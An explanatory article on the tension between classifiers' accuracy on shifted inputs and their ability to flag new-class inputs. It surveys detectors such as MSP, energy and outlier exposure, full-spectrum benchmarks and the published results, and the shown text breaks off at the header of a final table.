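# The trade-off between out-of-distribution generalisation and out-of-distribution detection in classifiers

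## What do the two abilities mean, and how are they measured?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and a modern neural network usually does well on new inputs from the same source. Once deployed, it also receives inputs from outside the distribution that supplied the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers want the classifier to label such an input correctly if it shows a familiar class in an unfamiliar way, which is called OOD generalisation, and to flag the input if it belongs to none of the classes, which is called OOD detection. Several research groups have found that training a network for one of these abilities can weaken the other, and some of them have published methods that they say avoid the loss.

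*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. Suppose the car's classifier has three classes (car, truck and bus) and was trained only on photographs of vehicles in sunshine. Another photograph of a car in sunshine is in-distribution (ID) data. A photograph of a car in snow is a shifted input. The car looks different, which researchers call covariate shift, but "car" is still the right label. A photograph of a deer is a new-class input, an example of semantic shift, and all three labels are wrong for it.

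The training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while the set of labels stays the same. Semantic shift changes P(Y) and also P(X), since new kinds of things look different too. The deer therefore differs from the training photographs in both appearance and kind, and appearance alone does not show which response is right.

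Both terms depend on the training set, so the deer is ordinary data for a wildlife classifier. The line between the two shifts also depends on how finely the classes are divided. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has automobiles and trucks, while the related CIFAR-100 has a separate class for pickup trucks. Researchers routinely use one set as ID data and the other as new classes, so a pickup truck can count as unfamiliar to a network trained on thousands of CIFAR-10 trucks.

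### From logits to an alarm

A neural classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the car in the sun produces the logits (6, 1, 0) for car, truck and bus, the exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, so "car" gets a probability of 403.4 / 407.1, or 0.99. If the deer produces (2, 1, 1), the exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 2.7, and "car" gets 0.58. The prediction for the deer is still "car", because softmax divides all the probability among the three classes and leaves none for "something else".

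The highest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the simplest possible detector, which treats a low MSP as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The MSP is useful for ranking inputs by familiarity, but it can't be read literally as a probability. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 0.91, which would indicate strong confidence that the noise was a digit. The detector could still work because it needs only a difference in scores, and real digits usually scored higher than the noise.

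The main rival to MSP is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute from the same logits f₁ … f_K of a classifier with K classes:

E(x) = −log [exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x)]

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. The car in the sun has energy −log 407.1, about −6.0, and the deer −log 12.8, about −2.6. (Many papers flip the sign so that familiar inputs score high.) The logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Adding the largest logit cancels the overall level of the logits, so the MSP depends only on the gaps between them. For example, the logits (12, 11, 11) have the same MSP as the deer's (2, 1, 1), 0.58, but an energy of −12.6.

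Liu and colleagues give a real example in which the overall level of the logits matters. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes, had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart for a detector to use. Energy was the better detector on average over six sets of new-class images, though MSP ranked inputs better overall on two of them, textures and house numbers. The theoretical argument for energy is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. They argue that ordinary training lowers energy on ID data because it raises the logit of the correct class. But adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so the loss alone does not determine the level that the energy score relies on.

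A threshold turns either score into a decision. With a threshold at an energy of −4, the detector accepts the car in the sun at −6.0 and flags the deer at −2.6. Nobody can list in advance every new kind of input a deployed system will receive, so practitioners usually set the threshold on ID data, at a level that accepts nearly all of it.

A car in a blizzard, or a badly blurred one, could also produce the logits (2, 1, 1), with some evidence for "car" and little for anything else. The prediction is correct, but the energy is −2.6, so the detector flags the image. No other score based only on the logits would fix this, because identical logits always get the same score, whether they came from a deer or a blurred car. Hendrycks and Gimpel designed MSP to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution images, and it separated the two from correctly classified images about equally well. On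 CIFAR-10, MSP ranked a correctly classified image above a misclassified one 93% of the time, and above a photograph of an unrelated scene 95% of the time. A low score suggests that the input was hard to classify, but doesn't show why.

### The four measurements

Bai and colleagues measure a system's performance separately on each kind of input. ID accuracy is the share of ID test inputs whose predicted class is correct, and OOD accuracy is the same share among shifted inputs. The detector's decisions don't affect either measure. If the classifier labels a car in snow "car" and the detector flags it, the prediction still counts as correct in OOD accuracy, so a system could reach 100% OOD accuracy while withholding all of those answers from its user.

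The usual measure of detection is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of new-class inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. Here are invented energies for twenty photographs of vehicles in the sun and ten of animals.

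| Inputs | Energy scores, from most to least familiar |
|---|---|
| ID (20) | −9.1, −8.7, −8.4, −8.2, −8.0, −7.9, −7.7, −7.5, −7.4, −7.2, −7.0, −6.9, −6.7, −6.5, −6.3, −6.0, −5.8, −5.3, −4.6, −2.9 |
| New-class (10) | −6.1, −4.9, −4.2, −3.8, −3.5, −3.1, −2.8, −2.6, −2.2, −1.9 |

Accepting 95% of the ID inputs means accepting nineteen of the twenty, so the threshold is −4.6 and only the vehicle at −2.9 is wrongly rejected. Two of the ten animals, at −6.1 and −4.9, are wrongly accepted, so FPR95 is 20%.

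AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random new-class input is scored as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. In the table, the animal has the higher energy in 189 of the 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs, so the AUROC is 94.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reverses the roles in FPR95. It treats outliers as the positives, sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, and counts false alarms among the ID inputs. On the scores above, catching at least 95% of the ten animals means catching all ten, which requires lowering the threshold to −6.1. That also flags five of the twenty vehicles, so FPR95 is 25%. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 values from papers that use different conventions are not comparable.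 Whichever convention is used, none of the headline figures accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags the other 5%, so if a camera sees a thousand ordinary vehicles for each deer, the detector raises about fifty false alarms for every deer it might catch.

### Two families of detector

MSP and energy, as described so far, are post-hoc detectors, meaning that they are computed from a trained classifier without changing it. ODIN, introduced by Liang and colleagues, is also post-hoc. It divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before applying softmax, and nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. The nudge tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones, which widens the gap between them. On one network for CIFAR-10, with cropped photographs from another dataset as the unknowns, FPR95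 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the nudge on a thousand held-out images from each unknown dataset, which would not be possible in a real deployment, though they report that the choice of tuning data made little difference.

Other post-hoc scores use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reviews one such score, the distance from an input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example. Features carry more information than logits, so such a score could in principle separate a deer from a blurred car when their logits match.

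A post-hoc detector doesn't change the classifier, so it cannot make the classifier's predictions worse. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that correctly labelled 96.11% of clean test images and 87.35% of noisy ones. Switching from MSP to energy cut its FPR95 from 41.96% to 32.45% without changing either accuracy. However, the classifier's training still affects the scores the detector uses. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of one network design, each trained with a different strategy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No detector was best for every model. Detection improved with ID accuracy at first, then declined once advanced training recipes had pushed accuracy past the baseline.

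The second family changes the training itself. Engineers collect auxiliary outliers, extra images from outside the known classes, and teach the network to be unsure about them. In general form they minimise

(average classification loss on ID data) + λ × (average penalty on outliers)

where the weight λ sets how much detection counts against classification. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used an early version, and Hendrycks and colleagues made the approach popular under the name Outlier Exposure. Their penalty for an outlier is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's probabilities p₁ … p_K:

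−(1/K) × [log p₁ + … + log p_K]

This loss is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The entropy (the spread of the prediction) is then at its highest, so later papers call this the entropy version. With three classes, the minimum loss is log 3, about 1.10. An outlier with the deer's logits (2, 1, 1) has a loss of 1.22, close to the minimum. An outlier that the network confidently classifies as a car, with logits (6, 1, 0), has a loss of 3.68.

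The energy version, from Liu and colleagues, penalises an outlier by max(0, m_out − E(x))², which is zero once the outlier's energy E(x) rises above a chosen margin m_out. A matching term, max(0, E(x) − m_in)², penalises ID inputs whose energy is above a lower margin m_in. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that this acts directly on the energy gap between known and unknown inputs, whereas Outlier Exposure forces the probabilities towards uniform. For example, if m_out is −2, a hypothetical outlier with logits (1, −5, −5) has an energy of −1.0 and receives no penalty, although the network gives one class a probability above 0.99. Under Outlier Exposure, the same outlier would receive a penalty of 4.0.

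Fine-tuning with either the entropy penalty or the energy penalty greatly improves detection. Liu and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, where the unmodified network had an average FPR95 of 51.04% with MSP and 33.01% with energy. The entropy penalty lowered it to 8.53%, and the energy penalty to 3.32%. Detection was harder on CIFAR-100, where the unmodified network had an average FPR95 of 80.41% with MSP. The entropy penalty lowered that to 58.10%, and the energy penalty to 47.55%.

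How far these gains extend to new kinds of image depends on the outliers used in training. When Lee and colleagues used house numbers as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of house numbers it flagged rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share it flagged of indoor and outdoor scenes, which it had not trained on, fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. The network had learned to flag house numbers in particular, so Hendrycks and colleagues drew their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of web images. They found that the resulting detectors also worked on kinds of image absent from training.

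Training a classifier to be less confident on OOD inputs might make it less accurate. Lee and colleagues raised this concern themselves, but reported an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 80.56% with the training and 80.14% without it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible, and Liu and colleagues also found almost no change. These findings all concern ID accuracy. A network could remain as accurate on cars in the sun while becoming less accurate on cars in the snow, and a test on ID images would not reveal it.

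### Two meanings of "OOD generalisation"

So far, OOD generalisation has meant a finished classifier's accuracy on shifted inputs from known classes, without further training. Other papers use the term for how well a network's features transfer to new tasks. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) freezes a network trained on ImageNet and replaces its final layer with a new linear classifier, trained separately for each of nine other datasets. Its measure of "OOD generalization" is the accuracy of these linear probes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) also study feature transfer in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*

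Transfer accuracy and accuracy on shifted inputs can diverge. The probe is trained on labelled examples of the new classes, whereas a deployed classifier gets no labelled examples of cars in snow. The two also relate differently to detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports detection error and transfer error on the same images of flowers, birds and aircraft. The original classifier should flag a flower, and a new linear layer should name it. These are separate outputs, so any conflict must lie in the features. With the car in the snow and the deer, one finished model must keep high confidence in its label for the car and have low confidence for the deer. Evidence that detection trades off against one kind of generalisation therefore does not establish a trade-off with the other. From here on, "generalisation" means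 accuracy on shifted inputs unless the text says "transfer".

### How the two lines of research parted

Researchers built detectors before they distinguished shifted inputs from new-class inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel set out the detection problem in 2016, they asked only whether an input came from a different distribution. Their tests included speech recordings mixed with airport, street or restaurant noise, in which a listener could still follow the speakers clearly. Under the later definitions, these recordings are examples of covariate shift, and the right response is to transcribe the words.

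In Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments, MSP was worse at detecting noisy recordings when the network was more robust to noise. Noise more than doubled the first network's errors, and MSP detected the noisy recordings almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 98% to 100%. The second network's error rate was 29.69% on clean speech and 30.43% on distorted speech, but its AUROCs ranged from 68% to 94%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax scores alone were no longer useful. The networks also differed in design, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the pattern makes sense because MSP detects noise through the drop in confidence it causes, and that drop is smaller in a robust network.

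As the field grew, researchers came to study the two abilities separately, with different datasets and measures of success. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, and by the time of their survey researchers mostly used covariate shift to test generalisation and semantic shift to test detection. Those working on detection could report FPR95 and ID accuracy without testing their networks on familiar classes in new conditions, such as a car in the snow, and those working on robustness had no reason to include unfamiliar classes, such as deer.

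In 2023, Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers had pursued the two problems independently. Their method, SCONE, trains one network for both tasks using unlabelled data from deployment, an approach they said they were among the first to take. A year later, Zhang and colleagues measured OOD accuracy for detectors that the field had judged mainly by their detection scores. They also published a theorem that relates a network's error on shifted inputs to how uncertain it is about inputs from new classes.

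## Should a shifted input be answered or flagged, and what do current detectors do?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector is wrong to flag a photograph of a car in snow. The flag is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find new classes, but correct if it is meant to find inputs unlike the training data. If it is meant to catch the classifier's errors, the flag is correct only when the classifier has mislabelled the image. Published tests use all three standards, so the same detector can do badly in one paper and well in another without any change in its scores.

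### Three standards for a flag

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) define a setting, which they call full-spectrum detection, where a detector should flag only new classes. A car in snow still counts as a known input, so flagging it is a false alarm. They argue that the primary goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, and that a test contradicts this goal if it leaves out shifted images or rewards detectors for flagging them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) apply the same rule when comparing about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an altered picture of a dog something new.

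The rule needs a clear boundary around each class, which a trained network may not have. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier with two classes, dogs and vehicles. If it has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is unclear whether a cat belongs to a new class or is an unusual example of "animal".

The case for flagging shifted inputs comes from high-risk uses such as medicine. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on photographs without ink marks or colour charts to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. They then tested whether detectors flagged photographs that did contain them. An ink mark doesn't change the diagnosis, but it can hide or distort the visual evidence for it. The network may still give the right label with high confidence. Anthony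 and colleagues would discard even that answer, because it was right only by coincidence.

They stop short of asking detectors to flag every change. Shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, they write, and nobody has a universal line between the two. Their target is inputs outside the model's reliable operating conditions. (They cite OpenOOD v1.5 as a work that treats shifted images as OOD, although it counts them as ID.)

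Their results support the concern, with accuracy falling by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. But the test is broader than this argument justifies. A 20-point fall means a net twenty extra errors in every hundred photographs, while the benchmark requires all hundred to be flagged, including any in which the lesion is still perfectly visible.

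Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose detecting the examples that a deployed model cannot predict correctly, whatever the cause. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this "failure detection". A car in snow counts as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD otherwise. A deer is always OOD for the vehicle classifier.

Failure detection measures what a user most needs to know, which is whether to act on the classifier's answer. Benchmark designers also do not have to decide how much snow makes a photograph abnormal. However, the correct decision depends on the model, so a detector should accept a photograph if one network classifies it correctly and flag the same photograph if another misclassifies it. A flag also no longer indicates novelty, because a misclassified car in sunshine should be flagged just as a deer from a new class should. As Yang, Zhang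 and Russakovsky note, some systems need to find new classes to collect data on them and learn them, and a mixture of deer and misclassified cars is less useful for that.

### The same flags under each standard

Suppose a classifier receives 300 photographs of cars, trucks and buses in snow and labels 225 correctly. Its detector flags 120 of the photographs, including 60 that the classifier labelled correctly.

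| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 60 | 165 | 225 |
| Wrong label | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 300 |

If only new classes should be flagged, all 120 flags are false alarms and the detector has wrongly rejected 40% of the images. If every image in snow should be flagged, the detector has 120 hits and 180 misses. Under failure detection, where only misclassified images should be flagged, it has 60 hits, 60 false alarms and 15 misses, so it has caught 80% of the errors and flagged 27% of the correct answers.

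Now suppose engineers improve the classifier until it labels 285 of the 300 images correctly. An ideal failure detector would have flagged 75 images before and would flag 15 now. An ideal detector of new classes would flag none in either case. An ideal detector of snow would flag all 300 both times, so a system that withholds flagged answers would deliver none of the 285 correct ones. This conflict between generalisation and detection comes from defining the detector's target as snow, and no training method could remove it. The narrower target proposed by Anthony and colleagues limits the conflict to images that have lost the evidence for a decision, where an answer would be of little use anyway.

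Under the full-spectrum standard, an ideal system could label all 300 vehicles correctly, accept them all, and flag every deer. Failure detection has the same ideal, because a classifier with no errors on known classes can fail only on new ones. When experimenters find a trade-off under either standard, it comes from the networks, scores and training methods they used, or from the images themselves. Some images don't contain enough information to identify the class or to distinguish a new class from a change of style.

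From here on, a detector's errors are errors under the full-spectrum standard unless the text says otherwise.

### Letters that look more familiar than digits

With post-hoc detectors, any conflict between generalisation and detection has to appear in which inputs they flag. Yang, Zhou and Liu tested this on digits, everyday objects and chest X-rays. Each of their benchmarks has ordinary ID images, shifted ID images, "near" new classes that resemble the training images, and "far" new classes that look very different.

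The digit experiment used a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. The known test images were 10,000 more MNIST digits, 9,298 digits from another handwritten collection, and 26,032 digits from photographs of house numbers. The near classes were letters and items of clothing in a format similar to MNIST's, and the far classes were textures, objects and scenes.

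On the classic version of the test, which leaves out the shifted digits, MSP had an AUROC of 88.77% on the letters and 99.44% on the clothing. When Yang, Zhou and Liu added the shifted digits to the known images, its AUROC fell to 32.54% and 39.71%, both worse than random guessing. In about two out of three random pairs of a letter and a digit, MSP gave the letter a higher confidence score.

The shifted digits outnumber the ordinary ones by more than three to one in this test, so they largely determine the result. The benchmark also measures only detection, not whether the network could read the house numbers. If it misread most of them, its low confidence was appropriate, and a failure detector would have been right to flag them.

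Yang, Zhou and Liu also examined why detectors had done so well on the classic test. The first layer of their network turns an image into filtered copies, called channels. They took the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which reflect an image's style much more than its content, and fitted a probability model to these statistics on the training digits. An image's score marks it as unfamiliar if these statistics are improbable for MNIST. On the classic test, the score had an FPR95 below 1% on all six sets of new-class images. On the letters, its FPR95 was 0.78%, compared with 43.09% for MSP.

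A detector can therefore pass the classic digit test almost perfectly by recognising MNIST's style, even if it has almost no information about whether the image shows a digit. The same detector would probably flag a seven on a front door. High scores on such a test are weak evidence that a detector responds to new classes.

### Subtracting the style

The same paper proposes a detector called SEM, which tries to remove style from the score. It uses two probability densities. The density p(x) comes from the network's final features, which carry information about both class and style, and p(xₙ) comes from the first-layer statistics, which mostly describe style. If class and style are independent, p(x) is the product of a class part and the style part p(xₙ), and a subtraction isolates the class part:

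SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

A high SEM score indicates a familiar class. In an invented example, an ordinary digit has log p(x) = −10 and log p(xₙ) = −4, which gives a SEM score of −6. A house number has an unusual style, so both terms are lower, say −16 and −10, and its score is also −6. A letter in MNIST's style might have −15 and −4, for a score of −11. On log p(x) alone, the house number at −16 looks less familiar than the letter at −15, but SEM correctly scores the house number higher.

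On the letters, with shifted digits among the known images, SEM reduced FPR95 from 99.97% with MSP to 10.93%. The gain on chest X-rays was just as large. The network had learned to recognise COVID-19 on images from one Spanish regional collection, and the shifted images were 375 positive cases from two other sources. Against bone X-rays and CT scans, the average AUROC was 21.70% with MSP and 97.24% with SEM. The gain was much smaller for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with corrupted images and photographs from another collection. The average AUROC on near classes rose from 71.55% to 75.73%, and energy had a lower FPR95 than SEM. SEM isn't purely post-hoc, since Yang, Zhou and Liu fine-tuned the network for ten epochs to sharpen the style estimate. This fine-tuning raised the average AUROC on the near classes of the digit benchmark from 83.03% to 88.47%.

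On the classic digit test, which contains no shifted digits, SEM accepted 90.69% of textures at the usual threshold, compared with 2.43% for MSP. A texture's unusual style is good evidence that it is not a digit, but SEM subtracts that evidence. Of these two detectors, the one that better tolerates new styles is therefore worse at detecting the new classes that are easiest to spot by style.

### The loss at ImageNet scale

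Small digit images might be a special case, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran full-spectrum tests on ImageNet classifiers with a thousand classes. They added three kinds of shifted image to the ordinary test set: photographs with artificial corruptions, renditions of the classes in other styles, and newly collected ordinary photographs. They used the same new-class images with and without the shifted images, so the two sets of results are directly comparable.

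Adding the shifted images to the test lowered AUROC on near classes by more than 10 points for most detectors. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near classes and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far classes. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy and changes the training as well as the score, had the smallest near-class fall, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It was therefore worse than MSP on the standard near-class test but better on the full-spectrum one. A user who chose a detector from the standard results could easily choose the wrong one for a camera that has to work in all weathers.

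Much of MSP's drop in performance probably reflects the classifier's own errors. The network labelled 76.18% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 54.35% once the test included shifted images, so its accuracy on the shifted images alone must have been lower. A low MSP on a misclassified image counts as a false alarm in a full-spectrum test but as a correct warning in failure detection.

If so, a classifier that is more accurate on shifted images should also produce fewer false alarms. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared six augmentation methods, which alter training images without changing their class. AugMix blends several altered versions of an image, DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through modified image-processing networks, and PixMix mixes in structured pictures such as fractals. The table gives full-spectrum results for these and for ordinary training, with three post-hoc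 detectors. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an input's features with stored patterns from the training data.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP, near / far | GradNorm, near / far | SHE, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 54.35% | 60.79 / 72.32 | 62.70 / 83.49 | 61.21 / 83.04 |
| AugMix | 57.46% | 63.14 / 74.62 | 67.10 / 81.29 | 69.66 / 83.06 |
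| DeepAugment | 57.82% | 63.51 / 75.40 | 65.66 / 76.27 | 68.27 / 78.85 |
| PixMix | 57.27% | 62.51 / 73.47 | 61.07 / 70.00 | 65.02 / 77.03 |

All six augmentations raised accuracy and MSP's AUROC on near classes. AugMix raised accuracy by 3.11 points and SHE's near-class AUROC by 8.45 points, so one change in training improved both generalisation and detection. On far classes, the outcome depended on the detector. PixMix raised accuracy by about 3 points but lowered GradNorm's far-class AUROC by more than 13 points, and none of the six augmentations improved GradNorm on far classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the network rely on features that belong to the class, which would explain the gains on near classes. They leave the far-class losses to future work. Each row of results comes from a single trained network, so differences of a point or so mean little.

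The table does not support a general rule that better generalisation weakens detection. It shows that whether detection weakens can depend on which detection score an engineer computes from the same network.

### Appearance against class

In most of these tests, new-class images differ from the training data in source as well as content. A detector might then flag a photograph because it came from a different camera or website. *ImageNet-OOD* removes as much of the difference in source as possible. The thousand classes in the standard ImageNet training set come from a larger collection of about 21,000 classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky drew their new classes from the same collection, which gave them 31,807 images in 637 classes.

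They first had to discard many candidate classes that were new in name only. "Frozen dessert", for example, overlaps with "ice cream", which is already an ImageNet class, and even human labellers struggle to tell a viola from a violin without seeing both. They excluded all organisms because the labels for organisms mix biological categories with everyday ones such as "herbivore". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six reviewing the images.

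Recent detectors lose most of their advantage over MSP on ImageNet-OOD, whose new-class images differ little in source from ordinary ImageNet images. Across 13 networks, MSP averaged an AUROC of 79.8% at separating the two sets, and the best of eight newer detectors averaged 80.7%. One of the eight, ASH-B, had beaten MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, a set of new-class images from another source, but was 0.3 points worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD.

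The next table adds shifted images. In the first three rows the known images are all shifted, and in the last row they are ordinary. The two halves of each row use the same images and scores, and differ only in what counts as a correct flag.

| Known images, tested against ImageNet-OOD | New classes: MSP | New classes: energy | Failures: MSP | Failures: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 55.5% | 51.5% | 80.8% | 75.5% |
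| Renditions in other styles | 48.0% | 38.9% | 76.1% | 66.4% |
| Sketches | 46.4% | 39.9% | 76.8% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 79.8% | 79.9% | 86.9% | 83.1% |

When the images of known classes were sketches, MSP was slightly worse than chance at detecting new classes but fairly good at detecting wrong answers. Energy was worse than MSP at both tasks on every shifted set, and detectors that use distances between features did worse still. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 26.3% on sketches, so it usually ranked a known object in a sketch as less familiar than an unknown object in a photograph.

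One photograph illustrates why energy degrades more than MSP. The classifier recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and with 98% confidence after Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the bird. MSP ranked the zoomed image as more in-distribution than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, while energy ranked it above only 83.7%, down from over 99% before the zoom. At such high confidence, the energy is almost exactly minus the largest logit, so the zoom must have lowered that logit while keeping it far enough above the others for the classifier to remain confident.

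Shifted images might be further from the training data than new-class images are, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared groups of images at similar distances. They used a separate network to measure how far each image lay from its closest ImageNet image. Energy and two other recent detectors still responded more strongly to familiar objects in unusual styles than to new objects in ordinary photographs. MSP showed no clear difference of this kind.

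They also tested detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a detector should do no better than chance, scoring near 50%. The detectors did score near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and treated noisy ones as familiar. Part of their response to image quality therefore exists before training.

The experiments also showed a conflict between finding new classes and finding failures, even without shifted images. Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as its score, scored 0.7 points higher than MSP at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD but 2.8 points lower at finding failures. The two detectors ranked the new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit's advantage came from ranking misclassified ordinary images as more familiar, which improves its results on new classes, where those images count as known, but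 worsens them on failures, where those images should be flagged.

### Are they good at flagging shifts, then?

Detectors react strongly but unevenly to appearance, so they may not suit a hospital that wants to know about every odd photograph. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods, and most detected an ink mark or colour chart more easily when its colour resembled that of a skin lesion. For example, the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training data, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

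Anthony and colleagues explain that colour differences between the marks tended to lie along feature directions in which the training images already varied a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to distance in those directions, so a mark in a very different colour can add little to the score. When they removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap narrowed for several of the feature-based methods.

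Only 22 photographs contained red ink alone, compared with 839 that contained black alone, so the headline comparison is fragile. The broader pattern has better support, because it persisted for most methods when the charts in other photographs were digitally recoloured, and it also appeared in pictures of pills and metal nuts with ink on them.

The classifier's robustness to some ink colours doesn't explain well why detectors miss them. Across colours, the fall in classification accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink, and methods that don't use the classifier at all showed similar gaps between colours. So these detectors raise false alarms about harmless changes in style and can still miss a mark that makes the classifier get many more images wrong.

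Training the network to ignore colour, using strong random colour changes, did not solve the problem. It lowered ID accuracy by 5.5 points. It raised the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC by 7.5 points on ink of dissimilar colours, but lowered the AUROC of another detector, DICE, by 11 points on red ink.

### Correct answers that nobody receives

In a working system, the classifier usually gives no answer to a flagged input, or a person takes over. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that false alarms on shifted images therefore undo some of the classifier's generalisation. In the example of 300 photographs in snow, the classifier labels 225 correctly, so its OOD accuracy, which ignores the flags, is 75%. The user receives only 165 correct answers, or 55% of the 300, because the detector flags the other 60.

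Of the 180 answers that pass the detector, 165 are correct, which raises accuracy from 75% to 92%. The detector withheld 60 wrong answers and 60 correct ones, so it is worth having if a wrong answer does more harm than an unnecessary check by a person, as is probably the case in a skin clinic. It may not be worth having if nobody is available to check the 120 flagged images out of 300.

False alarms can also cancel most of an improvement in the classifier. Suppose again that engineers raise its accuracy on the 300 photographs from 75% to 95%, while the detector still flags the same 120. At least 105 of those flags are now on correct answers. The user still receives only 180 answers, so the share of photographs that get a correct one rises from 55% to at most 60%. The user gains at most 5 points from the improvement, but a paper that reported only OOD accuracy would show a gain of 20.

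Engineers can loosen the threshold to accept more shifted images, but the detector will then also accept more images from new classes if the two groups have similar scores. In Yang, Zhou and Liu's digit experiment, when the threshold was loose enough for MSP to accept 95% of all known digits, including house numbers, MSP also accepted 99.97% of the letters.

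## Why does training a model to flag outliers lower its accuracy on shifted inputs?

Outlier training changes the classifier's weights, so it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A post-hoc detector may withhold a correct answer, but it leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. The early reports that outlier training caused almost no loss of accuracy were based only on in-distribution (ID) images, not shifted ones.

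Zhang and colleagues also tested shifted images in *The Best of Both Worlds*, using CIFAR-10 test images with added Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a network already trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with outliers from ImageNet-RC, a shrunken copy of ImageNet with about 1.28 million images. The entropy penalty, which pushes the network towards equal class probabilities on outliers, cut the FPR95 of MSP from 41.96% to 6.63%, but it also cut OOD accuracy from 87.35% to 72.57%. ID accuracy only fell from 96.11% to 96.04%, so an engineer who tested only clean images would have seen the large improvement in detection but not the drop in accuracy on shifted images.

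These figures are averages over five runs. OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.58 points without outliers and 3.87 points with them, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system receives each kind of input. Suppose a camera takes ten noisy photographs of known things for each photograph of something new. For every hundred photographs of new things, the detector catches about 35 more after outlier training, but the classifier mislabels about 150 more of the thousand noisy photographs. The detector may flag some of those errors, but flagging them does not recover the correct labels.

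The next table gives OOD accuracy under Gaussian noise for three sets of known classes. TIN-597 is a newer outlier set that came with OpenOOD v1.5. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes, with images of the other 800 classes as outliers. Each FPR95 column compares the same score before and after training with the matching penalty.

| Known classes, outliers | OOD accuracy, no outliers | OOD accuracy, entropy penalty | OOD accuracy, energy penalty | FPR95 of MSP, before → after | FPR95 of energy, before → after |
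|---|---|---|---|---|---|
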